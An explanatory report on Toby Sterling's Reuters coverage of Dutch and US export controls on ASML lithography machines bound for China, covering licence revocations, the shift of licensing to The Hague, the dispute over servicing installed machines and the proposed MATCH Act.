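# Toby Sterling's Reporting on ASML's China Licences and the Dispute over Servicing

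## Toby Sterling, ASML and the machines that need a licence

Toby Sterling is a Reuters reporter in Amsterdam who covers ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Nobody can mass-produce chips without these machines. Since 2018 US officials have worked to keep the most capable ones out of China, because advanced chips have military as well as civilian uses. But because ASML is a Dutch exporter, the Dutch government decides on most shipments. The Netherlands is a close US ally, but it does not want to harm its biggest company.

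In 2024 Sterling reported that the Dutch government had revoked part of a licence to ship two models of ASML machine to China, and that US officials were pressing for an end to the servicing of machines that Chinese factories already own. Sterling also reported that the Dutch government had taken over responsibility from the US government for licensing two older models.

Sterling doesn't only write about ASML. His other bylines include *Mink found to have coronavirus on two Dutch farms* and a story on the acquittal of a Dutch doctor in a euthanasia case. Insurance Journal's *Articles by Anthony Deutsch and Toby Sterling* lists stories on an insurer's flotation and a gas producer's liability for falling house prices. He was writing about ASML by January 2020, when he shared a byline with colleagues in Washington and San Francisco on *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China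 chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020), an investigation into a blocked sale to China.

Investigations of that sort rely mostly on unnamed officials. His breaking news stories, such as *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (September 2024), report what ministers and the company announce, with some paragraphs of background. He also writes explainers in question-and-answer form. The most relevant here, *Why maintaining ASML equipment is the new front in US-China chip war* (2024), includes several judgements that he doesn't attribute to anyone, for instance that ASML's machines are "somewhere between difficult and impossible to replace". He is assessing the equipment there, not whether the export controls are a good idea.

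### What the machines do

A chip factory, or fab, builds a chip layer by layer. For each layer, it deposits a material on the wafer and coats it with a light-sensitive film. The lithography machine then projects light through a blueprint of the pattern, called a mask, and shrinks the image onto the film. Baking and developing fix the pattern, and reactive gases etch away the excess material. The whole process can take six months, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report.

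How fine a pattern a machine can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k1 accounts for everything else in the process and cannot be lower than 0.25 for a single exposure. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. A lens working in air cannot have an aperture above 1, which limits the smallest feature to about 48 nanometres. Immersion DUV machines keep a thin layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, so even with an aperture of only 0.33 their limit is about 10 nanometres.

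A fab without EUV can still print features below the immersion limit by multipatterning, which splits one layer's pattern into two or more coarser ones and exposes them in turn. Every extra exposure adds masks, process steps and chances of misalignment, so costs rise and the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, tends to fall.

Immersion machines are in dispute because of multipatterning. SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, has used it to make advanced chips on DUV equipment. In September 2024 Sterling reported that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected Chinese firms to reach the 7, 5 and eventually 3 nanometre levels this way (the figures are names for successive generations of chips). Fouquet added that yields would become too poor for this to make economic sense. He may well be right, but the conclusion that China can only make advanced chips at a loss suits his company,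 which sells the machines. A government that wants chips for its armed forces also may not need them to be profitable.

ASML names its immersion machines NXT followed by a number. The older models in this dispute are the 1970i and 1980i, and the newer ones are the 2000i, 2050i and 2100i. Both groups use the same light and print at the same resolution, but the newer machines have better overlay, which means they line up one pattern on top of another more accurately. A fab that exposes a layer several times depends on this accuracy.

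ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, which are at the top of this range. In DUV it competes with Canon and Nikon of Japan and, Sterling adds, with the Chinese firm SMEE at the lower end. The cost of catching up partly explains ASML's dominance. It spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025 and buys from some 5,100 suppliers, a few of which are the only source of key components. A rival would have to reproduce much of that network as well as the machine.

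The AI boom has made ASML even bigger. In *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, Gore-Langton (2026) reported third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion and net profit of €5 billion. According to Sterling, China accounted for 29% of ASML's sales in 2023, making it the company's second-largest market after Taiwan.

China looks closest to challenging ASML in immersion DUV. In July 2026 ASML's shares fell on a report by the technology site The Information that China would start making its own immersion machines on a large scale and supply them to several chipmakers (NL Times, *ASML stocks fall after reports of China producing advanced chip machines*, 2026). A production plan doesn't show how well the machines work, and overlay in particular is hard for outsiders to judge.

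### The EUV licence that expired

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML an export licence, the permission a company needs to ship a controlled product abroad, for one EUV machine for a Chinese customer. ASML never named the customer, but Nikkei and others identified it as SMIC. The $150 million machine was never shipped. The investigation that Sterling co-wrote in January 2020 explains why, and it is the best guide to what followed. US officials found that they had no legal power to block the export of a Dutch machine, so they set about persuading the Dutch government to use its own powers.

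US officials first looked for a legal basis to require a licence themselves. Under the de minimis rule, the US government can require a licence for a product made abroad if US-made components exceed a set share of its value. For many high-tech goods bound for China that share was 25%, so a $150 million EUV machine would have needed more than $37.5 million of American content. Two sources told Reuters that the US Department of Commerce audited the machine, and one of them said it fell short of the threshold. One unnamed source is weak support for a finding so central to the story. However, the finding is consistent with the officials' later turn to diplomacy, which they would not have needed if the machine had exceeded 25%.

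US and Dutch officials held at least four rounds of talks. The two countries' defence officials also met several times, and meetings took place at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. In June 2019 the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, visited the Netherlands and urged the prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the sale. In public Pompeo spoke only of "our shared security interest" and did not mention chip equipment. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, the deputy national security adviser, Charles Kupperman, raised the matter with Dutch officials, and Rutte received an intelligence report on what China might do with ASML's technology.

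The sourcing varies by event. Three people told Reuters about Pompeo's appeal, while the account of the intelligence report comes from one former US official. The Dutch foreign ministry's public database of licences shows that ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and that the ministry granted no new one in the eight weeks when it would normally have considered a renewal.

The reporters wrote that the lobbying "appears to have worked", and that caution is about right. The licence had already expired when Rutte reached the White House, so the July meeting can only have influenced the renewal. The database records no reasons, and a Dutch spokeswoman would say only that the government has sovereign discretion over such licences. In January 2020, ASML was still waiting for an answer to a new application. But the government had approved the sale in 2018 and let the approval lapse after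 a year of pressure from its main ally, and that pressure is the best-supported explanation.

Sterling's later reporting leaves out some of this detail. He wrote in September 2024 that the Dutch government, under US pressure, had never allowed ASML to ship its EUV machines to Chinese customers, although it had formally allowed this for a time. No machine was shipped, which is what matters for Chinese chipmaking, and ASML maintains that none has been shipped since. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company's executives in 2026 that an EUV machine might be operating in China, which ASML denied.

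By late 2019 the Commerce Department was already considering lowering the 25% threshold for US control in some cases. In October 2023 it claimed control over the 1970i and 1980i, arguing that they contain some US parts.

### The order of September 2023

With EUV closed off, US officials turned to DUV equipment, the next class down. In *Pivotal chipmaking player ASML is about to help the U.S*, Meyer (2023) described half a year of American demands over DUV, followed in late January 2023 by reports of a deal between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. ASML did not take part in the talks, which Peter Wennink, its chief executive at the time, called "geopolitical, not geobusiness". When the Dutch government announced in March that it would control the "most advanced" immersion machines, ASML had no definition of the term. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls*, the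 company interpreted it as the NXT:2000i and all later models.

That reading proved correct. The Dutch government published its order, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), in the Staatscourant, the official gazette, on 30 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. The order requires a licence for 193-nanometre machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. By the formula above, printing features that small requires an aperture of at least 1.07, which in practice means immersion. The overlay limit separates the newer immersion machines from the older ones. The order contains no model names, but ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) listed the products that met the thresholds and said that the government would decide each application case by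 case.

The older machines came under Dutch licensing a year later, in September 2024. The Dutch list, set out in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), now covers immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. Control of the newer class moved to the European Union's common list at the same time, but this changed nothing for ASML, which needed a Dutch licence either way.

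The 2023 order does not name China either. The official reasoning cites advanced weapons and the need to check who will use a machine, and for what, before it is exported. In his explainer, Sterling wrote in his own voice that Dutch licensing policy is not aimed at China. That is accurate about the legal text but understates the policy's effect on China, since ASML warned its Chinese customers not to expect the newer machines from 2024 on.

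Sterling also wrote that Dutch licences "cover both exports and maintenance", and the whole argument over servicing depends on this point. The order bans unlicensed exports and has no separate article on repairs, but it applies to them through its definitions. Besides complete machines, it covers specially designed parts and accessories, software written for their use, and the technology necessary for that use, and EU export law defines "use" to include maintenance and repair. If an ASML engineer in China needs a controlled spare part or a software update from the Netherlands, the delivery therefore requires a licence. The order's wording is harder to apply to work that needs no such part or update and no controlled know-how.

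An applicant must name the destination, the recipient and the end user, and customs can ask for the sales contract and a statement of what the machine is for. The ministry expected only 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that. It can attach conditions to a licence, and can revoke one because of false or incomplete information, a breach of the conditions, or considerations of national foreign and security policy. The last ground is very broad, and the minister can invoke it even if ASML has done nothing wrong. Four months after the order took effect, ASML disclosed that the government had revoked part of a licence for the 2050i and 2100i.

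The ministry does not make public much of how it applies these powers. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* pointed out that the Dutch government could move from judging applications case by case to presuming that it will refuse them, and might never publish the change. The text of the order would stay the same, and outsiders would learn of the change from a company announcement or from officials willing to talk to a reporter.

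## The revoked licence and the return of licensing to The Hague

The Dutch and American governments both claimed a say over what ASML could sell to China, and for most of 2024 the company had to satisfy both. Late in 2023 the Dutch government, apparently at American urging, revoked part of a licence it had granted. In September 2024 it began licensing two older models that had until then needed permission from Washington.

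### Machines stopped in the last weeks of 2023

The revocation became public on New Year's Day 2024. ASML wrote in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the government had "recently" revoked part of a licence to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines in 2023, and that this affected a small number of customers in China. ASML did not name the customers, say how many machines they would lose, or give a date or reason for the decision. It said the effect on its 2023 results would not be material, but several machines could still have been affected. DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* put the price at €80 million to €90 million each, so three would have come to only about 4% of the sales ASML expected for the fourth quarter.

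The revoked licence covered shipments in 2023. ASML had already told Chinese customers not to expect licences for these models from 1 January 2024, but the government's decision stopped machines that the company could still have delivered legally before then. It also showed that a Dutch licence is not secure until the machine has left the country.

Reuters published two versions of the story on 2 January. Sterling (2024), in *ASML shares dip after Netherlands revokes licence for some China exports*, reported a 0.7% fall in the share price to €677.00. A fuller version, Reuters' *ASML shares dip after Netherlands pulls licence for some China exports* (2024), which Sterling wrote with colleagues in Bengaluru and Beijing, reported a 1.3% fall to €673.10. It added that China had provided 46% of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2023, more than any other market. Both versions mention US pressure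 only as the reason these models needed a Dutch licence, and neither attributes the revocation to the US government. A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson told Reuters only that the ministry reviews licence requests case by case on national security grounds.

Bloomberg's *US Pressured Netherlands to Block China-Bound Chip Machinery* (2024) went much further. Its unnamed sources said Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had called the Dutch government about the shipments in late 2023, and that Dutch officials told the Americans to contact ASML directly. US officials then asked the company to immediately halt some scheduled deliveries, and ASML cancelled them. Bloomberg wrote that ASML had held licences for "three top-of-the-line" machines. That probably means three models, since Bloomberg also said it was unclear how many machines were involved.

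According to Bloomberg's sources, ASML gave in to an American request to stop the deliveries, while ASML said the Dutch government had stopped them. Both accounts may be true, because a company that fails to deliver an €80 million machine needs a reason its customer can't easily contest, and a formal revocation is one. But no public source establishes whether ASML's concession or the revocation came first. ASML's statement, issued after Bloomberg published, acknowledged recent discussions with the US government, but only about the scope of a different American rule. The White House and the Dutch foreign ministry declined to comment. American pressure is the most likely explanation for the revocation, but the details of the phone call and the request come from anonymous sources.

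US officials had a reason to hurry. According to Bloomberg's *ASML's China sales surged despite secret Dutch deal with US*, the two governments had agreed in 2023 that ASML would give customers outside China priority for immersion machines until the new Dutch restrictions took full effect. Then demand elsewhere slumped, and ASML successfully lobbied The Hague for more licences for China. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 8% in the first quarter to 24% in the second and 46% in the third. In December, Chinese imports of lithography equipment from the Netherlands were worth $1.1 billion, almost 1,000% more than a year earlier. Bloomberg's sources said that ASML had complied with the terms of the agreement. Still, the US government had expected the agreement to limit sales to China, and they surged instead. The cancelled machines can only have been a small part of that increase.

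Beijing protested on 2 January. The foreign ministry spokesman, Wang Wenbin, called on the Netherlands to protect the countries' common interests and the stability of supply chains, and Bloomberg quoted a ministry spokesman who accused the US of "hegemony" and urged the Dutch to respect "the spirit of the contract". The point about contracts is serious, because these customers had ordered machines that the Dutch government had approved for export, and nobody accused them or ASML of breaking the licence's terms. Even the American rule of October 2023 let officials take account of contracts signed before it was published. But Staatscourant had published the ground for withdrawal in June 2023, so ASML and its customers knew that the government could withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign policy.

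### The American rule on the 1970i and 1980i

ASML's New Year statement also mentioned US restrictions on "mid critical" immersion machines for a limited number of advanced fabs. These restrictions came from *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, announced in October 2023 and put into effect on 17 November.

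The rule divides immersion machines by overlay at 1.50 nanometres, the same figure as in the Dutch order of September 2023. The newer models, at or below that figure, were already on the Dutch list, and the US left them under the ordinary 25% threshold for American content. The second class, above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, includes the 1970i and 1980i.

The Commerce Department set the threshold for the second class at zero in clause 734.4(a)(3), so a single controlled American component was now enough to bring a 1980i under US jurisdiction. The clause applied only if the machine would help make advanced logic chips, meaning chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, or chips whose transistors stand up from the surface instead of lying flat. It did not cover memory fabs or fabs making older kinds of chip.

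Under an exception in the clause, the zero threshold does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has put this equipment on its own export control list. The Bureau explained that it had no need to add controls of its own where another country maintained equivalent ones. In a footnote it named Japan, which had listed immersion equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands had listed only the newer class, so in practice the zero threshold applied to ASML but not to its Japanese competitors. The Dutch government could end American licensing by putting the older machines on its own list.

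Washington justified the rule by arguing that the Dutch order had left a gap. The older machines print features as fine as the newer ones, and a fab can tolerate their poorer overlay if it accepts a lower yield. Bloomberg had reported that SMIC used ASML's immersion equipment to make a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone, far more advanced than the US wanted China to be able to make. The Bureau argued that advanced chips would serve China's weapons programmes and military planning, and that Chinese policy deliberately blurs the line between civilian firms and the armed forces. The Bureau could also claim that the rule left most of ASML's trade alone, because the zero threshold applied only to advanced fabs.

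Companies and trade groups had already objected to the American approach when they commented on an earlier set of controls. They said that US law favours controls shared with allies, and that acting alone would encourage foreign manufacturers to design American parts out of their products. The Bureau replied that the threat was too urgent to wait for an international agreement. The objection about designing out American parts is stronger against a zero threshold than against the old 25% one. A manufacturer can stay below 25% by replacing a few expensive parts, but to escape a zero threshold it must replace every controlled part. That is hardly possible in the short run for a machine as complex as a 1980i, but the zero threshold gives ASML a stronger reason to try in the long run.

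### What happened to an order for a 1980i

Before 17 November 2023, ASML could normally ship an NXT:1980i to a Chinese fab without asking the Dutch or American government. The machine's overlay was not accurate enough to put it on the Dutch control list, and its American content was presumably below 25%, since the Commerce Department needed a special rule to cover it.

From that date, whether ASML needed a US licence depended on what the fab made. If it made 28-nanometre chips, the 25% threshold still applied and ASML could ship as before. If it made 7-nanometre logic chips, the zero threshold applied and ASML had to apply to Washington. The Dutch government had no formal part in the decision, even though the machine was being shipped from the Netherlands.

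The Dutch order of September 2024 changed the result for both fabs. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), published on 6 September and in force the next day, added this second class to the Dutch list, with the same overlay limits as the American rule. Because the Netherlands now listed the 1980i, the exception in the US clause applied. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) cites clause 734.4(a)(3) as the reason the company would now apply to the Dutch government rather than the American one.

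The licensing decision for the fab making 7-nanometre chips moved from Washington to The Hague. The change also widened the controls, because the Dutch requirement applies to every export outside the European Union, whatever the buyer intends to make. The order from the fab making 28-nanometre chips, which had needed no licence, now needed a Dutch one. The ministry expected nine applications at the start and about five a year afterwards. One licence can cover several machines, as the revoked one did, so these figures don't show how many machines were involved.

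In January 2025, the footnote in the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis U.S. content* still named only Japan. The bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the text of August 2026, adds the Netherlands, with a listing date of 9 September 2024. The delay in updating the footnote made no legal difference, since the exception depends on the foreign list and the footnote is only informational.

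### Did the Dutch government retake control?

Sterling reported the order under a headline in which the government "retakes" export control. In the article he wrote, in his own voice, that the government was "effectively retaking oversight" from the United States and aligning the two countries' policy. He also called the decision a practical move that should relieve some tension between the governments.

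The Dutch government had not previously required licences for the 1970i or 1980i, so "retakes" is not quite accurate for the licences themselves. But the government did recover the decision over a Dutch company's exports. That mattered to Dutch MPs, who, Sterling reported, had raised questions about what the American rule meant for national sovereignty. They had good grounds, because US officials had given themselves a veto over a machine built in Veldhoven if it contained even a single American component, and Dutch voters could not hold those officials to account. ASML had a more practical complaint, since it was struggling to keep up with two licensing systems.

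Opinion in The Hague was divided, though. Some officials accused the US of bullying the country's largest company, according to Bloomberg, but the justice minister, Dilan Yesilgöz-Zegerius, said in November 2023 that the government should have limited the exports sooner.

The trade minister, Reinette Klever, presented the order as a matter of Dutch security. In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024), she said that technological advances had made these exports riskier and that the country's leading position in the field brought responsibilities. The government added that the order was "not an export ban" and that it would judge each application on its merits.

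Klever had a real security argument. In June 2023 her ministry, under an earlier minister, had chosen not to list these machines. SMIC's 7-nanometre chip came to light after that decision, and it was good evidence that older machines could do more than governments had assumed. But the ministry didn't specify in the new order which advances had changed its mind, and the US government had made the same argument eleven months earlier. The Dutch government gained the right to apply the policy, but the content was American. Sterling noted that the Dutch adopted American wording the day after the Commerce Department updated its own rules.

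That right matters because The Hague can approve a sale that Washington would have refused. But if the Dutch government took the 1980i off its list, the exception would end and the American zero threshold would apply again.

The US government has since created another way to claim jurisdiction over the same machines. In December 2024 it moved them to a new code for equipment that it was releasing from stricter controls, according to the US law firm Blank Rome (2024). But under the current regulations, a single American integrated circuit can be enough to bring chip equipment of this kind under US jurisdiction. In January 2025 this rule covered shipments to certain blacklisted companies. By August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security had extended it to any facility in China that the exporter knows will use the equipment to make advanced logic chips or DRAM, a type of memory. This clause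 has no exception for countries with their own control lists. A shipment under US jurisdiction does not always need a US licence, and other parts of the regulations exempt some shipments, so the Dutch government has not lost what it gained in 2024. But the Commerce Department would have less to change if it decided to license these machines again.

### Licensing since 2024

The Dutch government widened its licence requirement for chip equipment again from 1 April 2025, through Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025). These orders show which products need a licence but not how often the ministry grants one, which is where Dutch and American policy could differ most. Van Gerven (2026), in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*, described ASML's immersion exports to China as only partly curbed.

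In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House of Representatives' China committee, said the list had missed a machine, the NXT:1965i. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), he wrote to the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, that ASML planned to start shipping it to China by the end of the year. He asked Rubio to make sure that the Dutch government treated it at least as strictly as the more capable 1980i at any Chinese fab.

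The loophole he described exists because the Dutch list and the American clause stop at an overlay of 2.40 nanometres, so an immersion machine that is slightly less accurate falls outside them. Moolenaar accused ASML of exploiting this. A less sinister reading is that ASML is selling what the governments' limit permits, which is how such limits normally work. The limit may still be in the wrong place, since a fab can partly work around poorer overlay.

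Moolenaar wanted Rubio to try diplomacy first, but his letter also asked that the United States act alone if the Dutch government declined to act. The Commerce Department would remove the upper overlay limit from its own rule and, if necessary, claim jurisdiction over the machines on the ground that they are products of American technology. The exception that protects Dutch licensing would not cover the 1965i until the Netherlands extended its own list to match.

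Others in Washington would prefer to end exemptions for particular buyers. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, recommends basing controls on what a machine can produce rather than on what the buyer says it is for. It also recommends that governments refuse lithography exports to China by default. The case for this is that officials can't reliably check what a Chinese fab makes after the machine arrives. However, ASML would lose sales to fabs making ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and the Dutch government would have little room to use the case-by-case judgement it won in 2024.

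The Dutch government has continued to cooperate with the US on chips while opposing the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to match American controls. In June 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed a declaration joining Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, in the same week that he was lobbying against the bill in Washington (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The government's tone had sharpened by November, when it called the bill's reach over ASML's China sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told MPs that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all if the bill became law (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb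 ASML sales*).

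## Whether ASML should keep servicing machines in China

Controls on new sales don't cover the machines that Chinese fabs already own. ASML sells its equipment with maintenance agreements, and its engineers, spare parts and software updates keep the machines running long after delivery. By early 2024 the Dutch government required export licences for the newest immersion models and had partly revoked one licence. US officials then turned to the machines already installed in customers' factories.

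### What Washington asked for

On 4 April 2024, Freifeld, Alper and Sterling reported in a Reuters exclusive that the Biden administration would press the Netherlands to stop ASML servicing some of its machines in China. Two unnamed people told them that Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export policy, would discuss the servicing contracts with Dutch officials and ASML the following Monday. One of the two said the US might also ask for a longer list of Chinese fabs barred from receiving Dutch equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry confirmed the meeting but not the agenda. ASML and the US Commerce Department declined to comment.

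The story cites two anonymous sources, but Estevez's public statements also support it. He had already said that the US was asking allies to stop servicing certain tools. A week earlier he had told a conference that the governments were working out "what is important to service and what is not important to service". The unnamed sources supplied the time, participants and subject of one meeting, which had not yet taken place.

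Estevez's wording also suggests that he wanted to end only some servicing. Freifeld and colleagues explained that he was trying to close a gap between US and Dutch rules. US rules already barred American firms from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs, but the Dutch rules did not go that far, so a fab could lose its American engineers and keep ASML's. The gap also cost American companies money. Applied Materials, a large US equipment maker, had to stop maintaining machines for some Chinese customers and lost $400 million of revenue in its 2025 financial year, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by TrendForce.

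The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the US of stretching the idea of national security and using "pretexts to coerce other countries". ASML maintained that it could service the machines it had sold, within limits on American content.

Christophe Fouquet, who became ASML's chief executive that spring, also questioned the American motive. Sterling reported that in September 2024 he told a conference in New York that the campaign against ASML's exports had become more "economically motivated". In October, Sterling (2024) reported that Fouquet believed European governments were starting to ask whether curbs on older technology were security policy or trade policy, and whether they worked.

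Fouquet has an obvious interest in this argument, and Sterling's two short reports give no evidence for it, but there is some elsewhere. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* presented a 2026 bill to stop allied companies servicing Chinese fabs as a way to level the playing field "for US tech". The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) complained of "Allied Asymmetry", meaning that allies sell tools and servicing that American firms may not. But the US government restricted its own companies first. If it had cared only about their sales, it could have let them keep servicing too. Security concerns probably produced the original ban, and the commercial grievance that followed now helps to drive the push to extend it to ASML.

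### How The Hague answered

Dutch ministers avoided a direct answer. Mark Rutte, still prime minister, met Xi Jinping in Beijing in the week before the exclusive and said Dutch restrictions were meant to disrupt business as little as possible. He would not say whether his government would refuse licences for ASML's Chinese customers. The foreign ministry repeated that it judges requests case by case and said it would weigh the risk of unwanted military use.

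Dick Schoof, who succeeded Rutte in July, put more emphasis on ASML. On 30 August 2024 van den Berg and De Clercq reported that he had called the company's economic interests "extremely important" and said the government had to weigh them against other risks. He also said ASML should not suffer under any circumstances. These statements seem to conflict, since weighing ASML's interests against other risks means that ASML may lose. A week later his government put the 1970i and 1980i on its control list.

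The economy minister, Dirk Beljaarts, took a similar position in Washington that September. In *On US visit, Dutch politician talks importance of ASML, China trade*, Psaledakis and Sterling quoted him as saying ASML must be able to do business "as freely as possible", within existing boundaries. But he was not responsible for export licensing, and he said he had not come to negotiate over it. His remark is better evidence of the government's message to Washington than of how it would decide a licence application.

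### Sterling's forecast

In a signed analysis of 7 April 2024, Sterling (2024) had already made his own prediction about what "case by case" would mean in practice. He expected the government to be "slow to approve Chinese maintenance requests in future and quick to deny them". He acknowledged that the government was reluctant to make a blanket decision and that Rutte's comments did not amount to the American policy of presuming refusal, but he thought the comments showed where Dutch officials were likely to start.

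One of his reasons was Russia. The Netherlands was supplying Ukraine with F-16s, and it held Russia responsible for shooting down flight MH17 in 2014, killing many Dutch citizens. After meeting Xi, Rutte called China's support for Russia a serious problem and asked China to do more to keep goods with military uses from reaching Russia. Sterling pointed out that ASML's machines and the chips made with them have military uses.

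Sterling also stressed Dutch dependence on the US. The government needed American support for Ukraine and for NATO, which Rutte hoped to lead, and it feared losing that support if Donald Trump won the November election. Refusing Washington over ASML would therefore carry risks well beyond the chip industry. Sterling added that officials in The Hague would struggle to establish from afar whether a fab's work had military uses. He didn't say so, but that uncertainty gives them a reason to refuse a licence.

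Dependence on the US is the more convincing of these reasons. American pressure had probably already stopped the EUV sale in 2019, while the analysis gives no example of a fab serviced by ASML supplying the Russian armed forces. But the forecast depends on American leverage lasting. Frans-Paul van der Putten of the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, told Sterling that if the US reduced its role in NATO, its influence over technology transfers to China would probably shrink. He added that the Dutch saw China as the only country that might have some influence on Russia, which is a reason not to antagonise China.

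Sterling also reported domestic pressure in both directions. The government was trying to persuade ASML not to move operations abroad, and a broad refusal to license maintenance would make that harder. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, wanted the Netherlands to regulate ASML together with larger allies, meaning the US for now and perhaps Europe later.

### The licences that expired at the end of 2024

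Some of ASML's licences to service machines and supply spare parts in China were due to expire at the end of 2024. On 29 August 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Schoof's government would probably not renew some of them. The sources expected the decision to cover ASML's best DUV machines. Van Gerven (2024) wrote in *ASML faces more restrictions in China* that Washington had reportedly threatened to block the servicing if the Netherlands and Japan did not, using the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology.

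The Chinese government objected before the Dutch government had announced anything. The state-run Global Times quoted Chinese experts who said the plan violated market norms and that American pressure on allies would backfire. In early September, the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported that Beijing was threatening to shut ASML out of the Chinese market. When MPs asked about this, Trade Minister Klever (2024) declined to discuss confidential diplomatic talks and said only that the Netherlands ultimately makes its own decisions.

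The government has not made public whether it renewed the licences, let them lapse or replaced them with narrower ones. On 18 December, less than two weeks before the licences were due to expire, Klever (2024) answered further questions about American pressure on ASML, but neither the questions nor the answers mentioned servicing.

Indirect evidence suggests that ASML kept servicing machines in China. In March 2025, Pandaily's *ASML* reported that the company said it would continue maintenance there and upgrade its Beijing centre. This isn't conclusive, because ASML could expand a centre for its older machines while losing permission to service the newest.

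ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a 2026 analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, says more specifically that ASML can still service advanced lithography machines in fabs known to make advanced chips, even where new sales of the same equipment would now be prohibited. The analysis draws on conversations with people in government and the industry, but cites no licensing decisions. The bill itself also suggests that servicing is still allowed, since its sponsors would have little need to stop Dutch servicing if the Dutch government had already done so.

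Sterling's forecast looks wrong so far if it means that refusal would become the norm. A weaker version could still be right, since the ministry may have delayed some applications and refused others, and no public figures show how often it did either. But the order of September 2024 confirmed, within five months, his broader prediction that the Netherlands would continue to align with the US on export restrictions.

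### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both US parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, to end the difference between American and allied rules. According to ChinaTalk, Congress was impatient with the Netherlands and Japan, which it thought had not gone far enough in the time the US had given them to follow its stricter controls.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), in the version drafted for introduction, would require US officials to list the equipment and Chinese facilities it covers within 60 days of the bill becoming law. They would also start asking allies to require a licence for any servicing at those facilities, and to refuse applications as a matter of policy. After 150 days, they would have to certify to Congress that every ally making such equipment had complied, or name those that had not. The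 US would then impose its own licence requirement on servicing, again with a policy of denial. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, only if allies were already taking verifiable steps. The Dutch government would therefore have at most eight months to comply.

The bill defines servicing very broadly, to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether on site or remote. It even includes sharing good maintenance practice. Advice that involves no controlled part, software or technology may not need a Dutch licence, but it would need an American one under the bill.

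Besides fabs that make advanced chips, the ban would cover any facility that SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or several other Chinese companies own or have ever owned, whatever it produces. A SMIC fab making ordinary 28-nanometre chips, which the American rule of 2023 did not restrict, could lose ASML's engineers. The bill exempts existing fabs in China whose owners are based elsewhere, unless ties to these companies bring the fabs under the ban. It also includes every immersion machine regardless of overlay, which would close the gap that leaves out the NXT:1965i.

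The bill separately calls for "countrywide controls" on immersion machines and defines those controls to include servicing, so officials could read it as banning servicing almost anywhere in China. In May, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), described the servicing clause to parliament more narrowly, as a possible licence requirement for certain end users. He added that the effect would depend on the implementing rules and any exceptions.

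Under the MATCH Act, US officials could lift American controls for an ally that adopted equivalent ones, returning licensing to that ally's government. They would have to reimpose the controls if the ally later weakened its policy. A similar exception allowed the Dutch government to take over licensing of the 1980i in 2024. It could then judge each application for itself, but under the MATCH Act it would keep control of licensing only if it refused applications.

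The House version also accepts allied policies "having the same practical effect", so the Dutch government could comply by turning applications down, without changing its law or naming China. In 2024, Sterling predicted that something close to this would happen even without an act of Congress.

ChinaTalk says the bill's controls could be nearly permanent, but the House version would expire after five years. According to the newsletter, the Senate version puts more emphasis on incentives for allies but is otherwise the same in substance.

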